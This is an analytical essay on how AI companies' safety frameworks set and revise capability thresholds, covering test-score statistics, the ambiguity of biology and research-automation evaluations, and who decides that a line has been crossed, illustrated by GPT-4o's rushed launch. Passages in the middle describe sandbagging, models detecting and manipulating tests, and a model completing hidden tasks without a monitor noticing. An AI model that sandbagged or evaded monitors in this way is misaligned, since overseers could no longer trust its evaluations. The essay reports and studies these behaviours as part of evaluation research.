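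The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to Fortune, the company would even consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

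A rival's release is a public event, so this clause gives the product team some of the advantage that a fixed trigger gave the junior evaluator in the invented case. The release puts the subject on the agenda, though somebody must still judge whether the rival's system is high-risk and whether its safeguards are comparable. The company must also acknowledge any adjustment publicly, which helps safety staff a little because it leaves a record.

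OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished replacement for its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, linked the company's new precautions to Astra's abilities and to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Constantin reported the same day that OpenAI would involve outside organisations in rewriting the framework, and that in July it had dissolved the preparedness team responsible for it. On 1 September OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to classify Astra as Critical. Four weeks later it wrote that it was working on a framework to codify its new guidelines for training.

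OpenAI does use numbers in another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements and depends on the amounts of computing power that laws specify. OpenAI contrasts this with the Preparedness Framework, its own approach to the most serious risks, which doesn't depend on those amounts.

### How numeric the early frameworks were

Google DeepMind followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. In the February 2025 version, it instead said it intended to evaluate its most powerful models regularly. The September 2025 version didn't restore the intervals. The change is modest because the company had only ever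 described the intervals as an aim.

Google DeepMind's thresholds were written as descriptions from the start. One of the 2024 thresholds concerned a model that could autonomously acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. An evaluator can test for parts of that, but she can't determine it from a number alone. Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons and OpenAI's ratings were similar. Most of the early numbers governed when a company tested, how much effort it put into the tests and how much safety margin it left.

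OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled, whereas Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. If a company's effective compute grew a hundredfold, a doubling rule would trigger six rounds of testing (2⁶ = 64), a fourfold rule three (4³ = 64) and a sixfold rule two (6² = 36). The time limits would add more rounds.

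A testing schedule gives safety staff some leverage, because they can't object to a danger they haven't found. It also gives them a clear claim on time and computing power when the product team wants both. But it doesn't specify what the company should do with the results. When Anthropic finished its round of tests three days late, for instance, the breach was not in itself a reason to hold back a model.

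The half-of-the-tasks trigger for autonomous replication is the main exception, and Anthropic removed it after thirteen months. A single case can't show that numeric limits on models are fragile. But the early frameworks provide almost no examples of safety staff using a dangerous score to stop a release, so claims that staff lost this power in 2024 or 2025 go beyond the evidence. Staff did lose certain test schedules, a rating scale at OpenAI and, most importantly, Anthropic's promise to stop.

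### Companies that kept or added numbers

Some developers instead adopted set tests. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set two pass marks for deployment in its August 2025 risk management framework. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons, and must be dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs. These are fixed triggers in the full sense because they concern the model itself, a colleague can check them in a minute, and they apply directly to the release decision.

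They aren't very demanding. A model that lies in 49% of cases on the honesty test passes. The limit on restricted queries is tighter, but an attacker can ask more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one answer in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 51% after 14 attempts and 90% after 45. (Real attempts aren't independent. A model may refuse one question every time and answer another every time, so persistence may help an attacker less than this, and a clever rewording may help more.)

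An evaluator at xAI who thought a model with a 40% dishonesty rate was unfit for release would have the same problem as the head of evaluations with a score of nine. xAI's limit is so lenient, though, that most of the worrying cases would probably pass.

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, set a stricter threshold in July 2024. If one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the company would have to put a full system of tests for dangerous capabilities in place before substantial further development or public release. The best public models at the time scored slightly below 50%, so a Magic model would trigger the requirement at about the point it reached the frontier. A programming score is weak direct evidence of danger, but it seems a well-chosen signal for when a small company should start spending money on safety tests.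 An employee could have invoked the threshold without knowing anything about biological weapons, and leaders can accept a requirement to prepare tests much more easily than a cancelled launch.

The South Korean internet company Naver took a similar approach to Google DeepMind's. Its 2024 framework called for evaluating the company's most capable systems every three months, or whenever their performance had increased sixfold. The quarterly date works well as a fixed trigger. The sixfold increase is harder to use because performance has no natural unit, so one team could report a sixfold improvement where another saw the same change as threefold.

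Anthropic has also added numbers, mostly to its threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It revised the definition in April and again in July. Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress and automated research is a plausible cause of much of that increase. The baseline for the doubling is the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

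Anthropic uses "double the rate" to mean two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Each year's gain multiplies the last, so double the rate would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year, not an eighteenfold one.

The July revision also specified that the threshold is met only if the overall rate of AI progress rises. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools keep it level, then AI is doubling the speed of research compared with what it would otherwise be, but the threshold isn't met. Anthropic argued that in this situation the trend might simply continue without accelerating, and it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

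In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Whether that is as close to Anthropic's threshold as it sounds depends on the baseline. A doubling relative to earlier progress would meet the threshold, but a doubling relative to what would have happened without AI would not. An employee who tried to invoke the number would first have to win an argument about the baseline, so it would give her about as much leverage as a judgment-based standard.

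Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons also changed in mixed ways. In February 2026 it covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. By July the company had lowered the required harm to a level comparable to or worse than COVID-19, but the model now had to be able to stand in for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds. The company also specified a team with, for example, millions of dollars to spend. The July definition is more detailed, and a safety officer could argue that it is either stricter or looser.

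Anthropic's clearest new number comes from outside its policy. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive announced a waiting period in an essay on his own website, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anyone with a calendar can tell when the 14 days are over. People must still judge which models advance the frontier, when training has finished and what the research is aimed at, but an engineer who sees a colleague using the new model for such research on the ninth day can make a simple complaint.

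The 14-day wait is lenient, as xAI's pass marks are. The Straits Times noted that Amodei had recommended waits of 60 to 90 days, and cited pressure from investors as one factor. Häggström (2026) called the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. Amodei described the period as an experiment and a small first step, and said that Anthropic might lengthen it.

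He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. During the delay, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. The delay combines a date with a judgment. Nobody at Anthropic has to argue for the delay before January, but anyone who wants more time after that will have to persuade leaders that progress has been unsatisfactory.

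The policy page that Anthropic updated on 2 December still listed version 3.4 as the newest, so the 14-day wait had not become part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which makes it harder for staff to rely on. Changes to the policy need the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect. Those rules don't cover a pledge in the chief executive's essay. Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise such steps over time, but until he does, the policy doesn't require him to ask the board before shortening the wait to seven days.

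## Why a test score rarely settles whether a model is dangerous

Anthropic's pledge to wait 14 days is easy to check by counting the days. A capability threshold is harder to check because it concerns what a model could do in the world, which nobody can measure directly before release. Companies instead test something easier and treat the result as a guide.

In the invented case, the chain runs from the wording of the threshold to the twenty practice networks, then to the score of thirteen and the limit of ten. Someone who wants to launch on Thursday can object at each step. Success against unguarded networks may not predict success against a bank. The model may have been lucky, or the testers may have given it more help than a real attacker would. Whoever set the limit may have picked ten only because it is half of twenty. If the score is nine, the head of evaluations can use most of the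 same objections to argue that the model may still be dangerous.

Developers have such doubts about their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes results from a test of whether a model can design DNA that suppliers' safety screening would miss. Anthropic plans to retire this test. The automatic grading can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that wouldn't, and the company increasingly doubts that a good score means the designs are biologically viable. So neither a high score nor a low one reliably shows how dangerous a model is.

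### Forty tasks and a pass mark of half

Even a well-chosen test contains only some of the tasks its designers might have used. Suppose it has 40, and a model crosses the line by completing at least half of them, the same pass mark that Anthropic once used for autonomous replication. Call the share of all such tasks that a model would complete its true rate. A model with a true rate of 45% ought to stay below the line, but the chance that it completes 20 or more of the 40 is

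Σ C(40, *k*) × 0.45ᵏ × 0.55⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.316,

where *k* runs from 20 to 40 and C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* tasks out of 40. It therefore crosses the line about 32% of the time. A model with a true rate of 55% ought to cross, but it completes 19 or fewer tasks, and so escapes, about 21% of the time.

The two figures differ only because a score of exactly 20 counts as crossing. If the policy said "more than half" instead of "at least half", the first model would cross 21% of the time and the second would fall short 32% of the time. This change in wording, which few people drafting a policy would think much about, shifts each error rate by ten percentage points.

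The invented test is even smaller. A model with a true rate of 50% would get into thirteen or more of the twenty networks about 13% of the time, so the product team could fairly ask for a retest. But it would probably not ask for one after a score of nine. Suppose the company retests with 40 new tasks only when a model crosses the line, and launches if the model passes either time. The model with a true rate of 55% then has a 38% chance of being launched (1 − 0.787²), up from 21% with a single test.

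Increasing the number of tasks to about 270 would reduce both error rates to roughly 5%. That is feasible for quiz questions but much harder for practice networks, because somebody has to build each one. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If six of the twenty networks share the same flaw, a model that can exploit it gets into all six, so the test provides less evidence than twenty independent tasks would. Rerunning the same tasks doesn't fix this, because it can't show how the model would have done on different ones.

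Combining many tests also leaves a good deal of uncertainty. Anthropic combines its benchmark results into a single capability index, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 (95% interval 158.2 to 169.0) and the earlier Claude Opus 5 scored 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1). A limit of 161 would have put the two models on opposite sides, even though their scores are barely distinguishable.

### How testers and models move the score

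Adding tasks to a test reduces errors from chance but not errors in elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Suppose a model completes 45% of tasks with the team's usual prompts and 60% after another week of work on prompts and tools. Its chance of crossing the line on the 40-task test rises from 32% to 93%. If the company had used 4,000 tasks with the usual prompts, it would have had a very precise estimate that still understated the model's ability.

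Changing a test's settings has moved real results across plausible safety limits. LinuxArena measures, among other things, how often a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitoring system noticing. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. The older Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time either way, against a weaker monitor. With a 15% limit, Mythos 5.1 would have failed with extended reasoning off and passed with it on.

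Anthropic also updated the software for a test of virology questions with images. Under the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, they scored 0.55 and 0.59. The company doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right, but if the limit had been 0.57, only Opus 5 would have exceeded it under the old version and only Mythos 5 under the new one.

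A test also has to assume some level of user skill. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the best out of the models. A company worried about amateurs could defend using either the novices' score or the models' own, since amateurs may get better at prompting.

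Models can also score below their ability because they refuse to do the work. Mythos 5.1 was prone to refusing in some of the biology tests, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. Refusals are visible in the transcript, but it would be much harder to spot a model that recognised a test and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Better prompts might not help, and the low score would make the model look safer than it is.

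In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic warned that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Two months later, its monitoring of Mythos 5.1's use inside the company found no sandbagging. But Anthropic also found the model to be among the most capable it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert tasks undetected, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This makes a clean test result somewhat less reassuring, though it doesn't show that a dangerous model has hidden its abilities to pass a test. The head of evaluations could say so in the meeting, but she would be asking for a delay over a hidden ability that nobody had found.

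### The zone of ambiguity in biology

In biology, where models have started passing the tests, Anthropic can no longer show that the risk is low, but it can't show that the risk is high either. It calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

The tests that companies can run quickly can rule out danger but can't establish it. If a model can't answer questions that virologists answer easily, it probably can't do a virologist's job. But a model that answers them well may still be unable to guide someone through months of laboratory work, so these tests lose most of their value once models pass them.

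By September 2026, Mythos 5.1 had passed most of the marks that Anthropic had set for notable ability. The first three tests below relate to Anthropic's threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons. The last two relate to its threshold for replacing the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons.

| Test | Mark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
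| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA suppliers' screening | All ten pathogens by at least one method | One of ten |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Better than three quarters of 57 human participants | Above the mark |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | Better than a basic use of a specialised protein model | Above the mark |

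Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether the model had reached the lower threshold, and treated it as though it had. The company determined, with some uncertainty, that the model had not reached the higher threshold, even though it had passed both relevant test marks. This was consistent with the company's earlier description of those tests as necessary but insufficient signs of danger. Anthropic relied instead on reports from experts who had tried to plan an attack with the model's help. They found that the model presented overly optimistic plans, made mistakes that only a specialist would catch and rarely produced new ideas.

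The experts disagreed when they rated the model from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts judged it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave it a 4, the score for matching a world-leading expert.

In a separate exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Teams whose biologist specialised in plant disease did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from that of the generalists, and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. A safety officer could cite this exercise as evidence that the model can replace scarce experts, and a colleague who disagreed could cite the experts' list of the model's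 mistakes. Anthropic's determination is reasonable on this evidence, but it didn't come from any of the scores in the table.

### Trials that finish too late

The obvious remedy is to test whether AI helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. At random, 77 were assigned to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without anyone teaching them the techniques. They worked on harmless stand-ins for the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, and the people judging their samples didn't know who had used AI.

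The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

A company that had promised to hold back its model if AI significantly raised novices' completion rate would have launched it on this result. But Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and so few people finished that the trial couldn't detect much. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have found a significant effect only about 36% of the time. In a later analysis, the researchers pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from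 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. People could therefore accurately cite the main result to argue for launching or the step results to argue for waiting.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later worked with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and at RAND to find out from the participants' notebooks where people had gone wrong in one task, assembling DNA. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that the hands-on work was the main obstacle. But many of them had also asked for wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41% (12 ÷ 29) instead of 21% (12 ÷ 56). Bad advice from the models was part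 of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes.

That reanalysis came out in November 2026, almost fifteen months after the last session. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), counted four frontier models that companies had launched during the trial. The work cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Anthropic had the same difficulty with a wet-lab trial it supported, whose results were ambiguous and arrived after more powerful models were available. The head of evaluations is asking for two weeks, but a trial like this would take eight weeks in the laboratory alone.

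Results from slow trials can still narrow a disagreement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's predictions. The METR article proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year to check whether quick tests are reliable, and relying on those tests for launches in between. This would work only where a company can tighten safeguards after release. It can't do that once it has published a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy.

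### Ruling out automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research has had a similar history, but the company also kept rewording the threshold as the tests became less useful. In March 2025, the lower of its two research thresholds covered a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. By July 2026, the nearest equivalent covered a model that could replace the company's entire research staff. A model as good as a new recruit but clearly worse than a senior scientist would have met the earlier description but not the later one, though it might still have qualified under the later threshold by greatly speeding up progress.

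Anthropic called the April 2026 changes mostly clarifications, and attributed the July ones to further issues raised in discussion, including what to conclude if AI was merely keeping progress steady. The April wording took effect five days before the company published its system card for Mythos Preview. People often find the flaws in a definition only when they try to apply it, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the wording to suit the model. But anyone who had prepared a case under the March wording would have needed to check whether it still held in April, and again in July.

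A test is saturated when models score so well that it no longer helps show whether they have reached the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous research were saturated by February 2026, when the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company based that determination mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

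The survey's key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen such answers could mean a risk of 1% or 49%. Staff also read in the opening lines that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model met the threshold, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

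Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic followed up only on the higher answers, so it would have missed anyone who misread the question and answered "unlikely." In its original review, METR (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

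METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this partly on its own tests and partly on the months in which the public had used the model without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. The second kind of evidence exists only after a launch, so a safety officer can't use it to decide whether to object to the launch.

Asking staff how much faster they work doesn't settle the matter either. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the average answer in Anthropic's survey was about a fourfold gain in productivity, but the company estimated that overall progress had sped up less than twofold. Both could be true, since researchers who write code four times as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish. In its contribution to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1, METR wrote that it suspected the fourfold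 figure was too high.

By September, Anthropic had stopped running many of the saturated tests. Its main reason for concluding that Mythos 5.1 hadn't reached the threshold was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and didn't find it close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic also cited a newer test, CoBench, in which a model is placed at a past moment in the company's records and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%. In the August risk report, which Mowshowitz discussed in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model scored 62.8%.

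Staff could cite the 85% mark, but it is mainly useful for ruling out a dangerous capability. A score of 60% is evidence that a model can't replace the researchers, but a score of 86% would show only that this test can no longer rule out that it can. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5 on CoBench, although Anthropic had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. The company's other evidence included internal measures of the pace of research, but Anthropic withheld many of them from the public and conceded that they would be slow to show a recent acceleration.

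The disagreement continued with the next model, and no test score could settle it. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed this threshold under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

### What a contested number is worth

The junior evaluator can still point to a score that anyone can check. But once somebody asks whether the tasks were realistic or the prompts too generous, the argument is between specialists, and she may be the least experienced of them. A strict rule would avoid this argument by requiring a delay regardless of what anyone thought of the test. But leaders who sincerely believe a test is misleading are unlikely to keep such a rule for long, and they will sometimes be right about the test.

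Her number therefore gives her less leverage than its precision suggests. It also gives the product team less, since a score of nine is as open to challenge as a score of thirteen. But if the launch goes ahead unless people agree that the model is dangerous, a long technical dispute favours the product team.

The best reply is that a threshold can be useful even if it doesn't accurately measure danger, provided that crossing it only forces people to stop and discuss the model. In the 40-task test, if crossing the threshold cancels a launch, the company will want few false alarms and will resist a low threshold. If crossing it only calls a meeting, the company can lower the threshold from 20 tasks to 16. The model with a true rate of 55% then falls below it just 2% of the time, compared with 21% before. The model with a true rate of 45% now crosses it 79% of the time, so there will be many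 more meetings, but a meeting is much less disruptive than a delayed launch.

Companies sometimes act on inconclusive results, as Anthropic did when it applied stricter safeguards in May 2025. With Mythos 5.1, it determined that the model hadn't reached the higher biology threshold, but still restricted access to more kinds of biological research than it had for weaker models, citing the model's advanced abilities in biology. The published account doesn't show whether a test score led Anthropic to consider the restrictions or whether anyone had to push for them.

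A meeting gives the head of evaluations a chance to speak, but no more than that unless the launch has to wait until the meeting is over. She also needs a test that still produces a useful score. A company that replaces a saturated test with its staff's impressions may judge the model better, but it also removes the score that would have triggered the meeting.

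## Who decides that a line has been crossed, and what presses on them

When tests stop being informative, someone still has to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. A framework's duties usually depend more on that decision than on the model's actual capabilities. Under Anthropic's current policy, for example, the threshold for automated research is met "if we determine" that one of two conditions holds. Even if a model could replace every researcher in the company, the duties tied to that threshold would not apply until the company concluded that it could.

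In the invented case, the head of evaluations could convince every specialist in the building that thirteen networks out of twenty is alarming and still lose if the people who make the determination disagree. So it matters who they are, who can overrule them and what they would lose by agreeing with her.

### Who makes the determination

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report and colleagues comment on its weaknesses. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release. They then send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors therefore see an evaluator's written objection even if the chief executive rejects it, but only after the decision. Neither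 body votes beforehand unless the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from rivals' models.

The Responsible Scaling Officer also rules on what the policy means and receives reports that someone has broken it. An evaluator who thinks the officer has misread a threshold would be disputing the reading of the person who settles such questions. (Staff can report a violation to someone else, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member.)

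The risk report must cover the danger that remains after safeguards, whether Anthropic believes it has crossed each threshold, and why the benefits justify the risks. At least 200 employees receive it unredacted, so many people can check the reasoning. But the reports come out every three to six months rather than with each model. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

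Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out too much. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each declare that too much is missing, and the other three can't block the finding. No such arrangement exists for the capability thresholds, and a single director can't declare that one has been crossed.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee oversees those decisions. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an article from April 2025, noted that OpenAI's new framework didn't identify the group's members. It also reported that in September 2024 the chief executive, Sam Altman, had left the committee that reviews his decisions, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its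 chair.

The directors also have a legal reason to resist commercial pressure. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The requirement helps safety staff mainly when a dispute reaches the board.

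Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI must also document why it accepts a risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may stop holding. This record could be very useful to an evaluator. If the company has written that a release is safe as long as a certain filter works, and the filter fails, she can argue from the company's own reasoning.

Google DeepMind gives the decision to committees. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, a model that has reached a threshold can go on general release only after the appropriate corporate body judges the safety case adequate. The framework mentions three councils that might review the company's response, including one devoted to the safety of very advanced AI, but only as examples, so an evaluator couldn't tell from the text which council makes the final decision.

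Financial pressure on the people in these roles is probably growing. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expects Anthropic's planned public share sale to put increasing pressure on its unusual governance. *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, notes that OpenAI was preparing its own public share sale when it dissolved its preparedness team and moved its duties to other groups.

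### The release of GPT-4o

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 is an unusually well-reported example of a company deciding under pressure whether a model had crossed a line. OpenAI's first framework, which barred the release of any model whose risk was still rated above medium after safeguards, was then five months old.

*OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, The Washington Post, 2024) reports that leaders had set a launch date in May and that members of the safety team felt pressed to rush the new tests to meet it. The testing took one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and one person complained that the company was planning to celebrate before it knew whether the model was safe to launch.

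The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) reported that safety staff had nine days to test the model. Executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. The staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their work. The first results, based on incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough. After the launch, further analysis found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs and get them to do dangerous or illegal things. The team told senior executives and worked on a fix, but some employees thought that more time would have let them catch the problem before the launch.

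OpenAI told the Post that it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the schedule had been tight and that the company was rethinking its approach.

OpenAI broke its own rule only if the late analysis put GPT-4o above medium risk, because the framework allowed the release of models rated medium or lower. In the safety report it published that August, OpenAI rated the model just inside medium for persuasion and low in the other three areas. In one test, the model's writing on political topics was more persuasive than human writing in three cases out of twelve, though not overall. The published rating suggests that the framework permitted the launch, although by August the team had also had three months to work on a fix.

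A stricter limit probably wouldn't have changed much. If the framework had barred any model rated above low for persuasion, the data would still have been incomplete on launch day, and the first results would still have looked reassuring. The limit would have stopped the launch only if the full analysis had arrived in time. It would also have given executives who wanted to launch before Google's conference a much stronger reason to hope for a low rating.

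The staff needed protection for the testing itself. If the framework had required three weeks between the final version of a model and its release, they could have objected in early May that the schedule broke the rule, before anyone knew how persuasive the model was. OpenAI's leaders could have waived the requirement, but they would have had no reassuring test result to cite.

Eleven months after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, so a team like GPT-4o's testers would no longer have a persuasion rating to finish before a launch. By May 2026, OpenAI had listed "harmful manipulation" in its separate framework for legal requirements, but it called its approach "exploratory" and published no capability levels for that risk. It argued that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than testing beforehand.

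### Karnofsky's argument

GPT-4o's testers were short of time. Holden Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's policy, describes a pressure that could distort a decision about whether a line has been crossed even if testers had all the time they wanted. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which he defends in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) with roughly this argument.

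1. Anthropic's leaders see a reasonable probability that its models will cross the old policy's higher thresholds, for weapons and for automated research, within two years.
2. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Anthropic couldn't achieve this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting its models so tightly that the effect would be similar.
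3. A pause by one company would damage it badly and do the public little good. Competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and the evidence of danger would be too unclear to persuade governments.
4. The people who assess the models know this.
5. They therefore feel "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lack the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards will be good enough.
6. If the company removes the consequence, it can describe the risk more honestly.

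The third step relies on what Karnofsky calls a "grey zone", where a company can show neither that its model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic faced this in biology, and he expects it to be in that position for a long time. He thinks that if Anthropic paused there, people would mostly accuse it of crying wolf.

Karnofsky is well placed to know about the pressure, since he made the policy his main work at Anthropic in January 2025 and advised the Responsible Scaling Officer. He also has a stake in the matter, having pushed for the rewrite for about a year and defended it on the day it came out. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and one commenter complained that other critics had overlooked his financial interest. But the admission that the company's risk assessments were under this sort of strain is more believable because it is unflattering to Anthropic.

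Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. When a critic took the pressure as a sign of bad governance, he replied that he had meant psychological pressure, like the ordinary reluctance to admit a mistake, and not pressure from executives. This makes the claim more modest but harder to check. People under psychological pressure often can't tell whether it has changed their judgment, so his confidence in the calls is weaker evidence than his report of the pressure.

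The argument has some support from another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, who wrote, in Mowshowitz's account of the dispute, that precise thresholds tied to a halt had "distortionary effects on incentives and epistemics". The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 may also support it, since only the worrying answers were followed up, and pressure could produce such uneven checking without anyone intending it. But the survey is weak evidence for this mechanism, because the threshold in that case required a written argument about safety, which is much less disruptive than a pause.

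OpenAI determined that Astra had met its Critical threshold, which counts against the argument because leaders can evidently find that a model has crossed a line even when the rules then require a halt. That decision may have been easier because OpenAI itself decides when the halt ends, and because the Hugging Face incident had made the danger harder to deny.

Karnofsky's argument, sometimes taken as a case against fixed triggers, is about thresholds written as verbal descriptions. He describes the effect of combining a vague condition with a very severe consequence. Pressure has much less influence on whether a line is judged to have been crossed when the condition is a score above ten or a date on a calendar.

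### What the critics replied

A commenter called aysja agreed that the pressure existed but drew the opposite conclusion. If the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate a danger, aysja argued, that casts doubt on whether the company can govern itself at all. Anthropic had responded by committing itself to less. Aysja added that the temptation would return in other forms, because commercial success and safety will conflict more as models improve.

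Removing a company's duty to pause makes it easier to admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission then achieves less. An evaluator at such a company may get an honest risk report that fully agrees with her and still see the model launched, in which case her best hope is that the report embarrasses someone.

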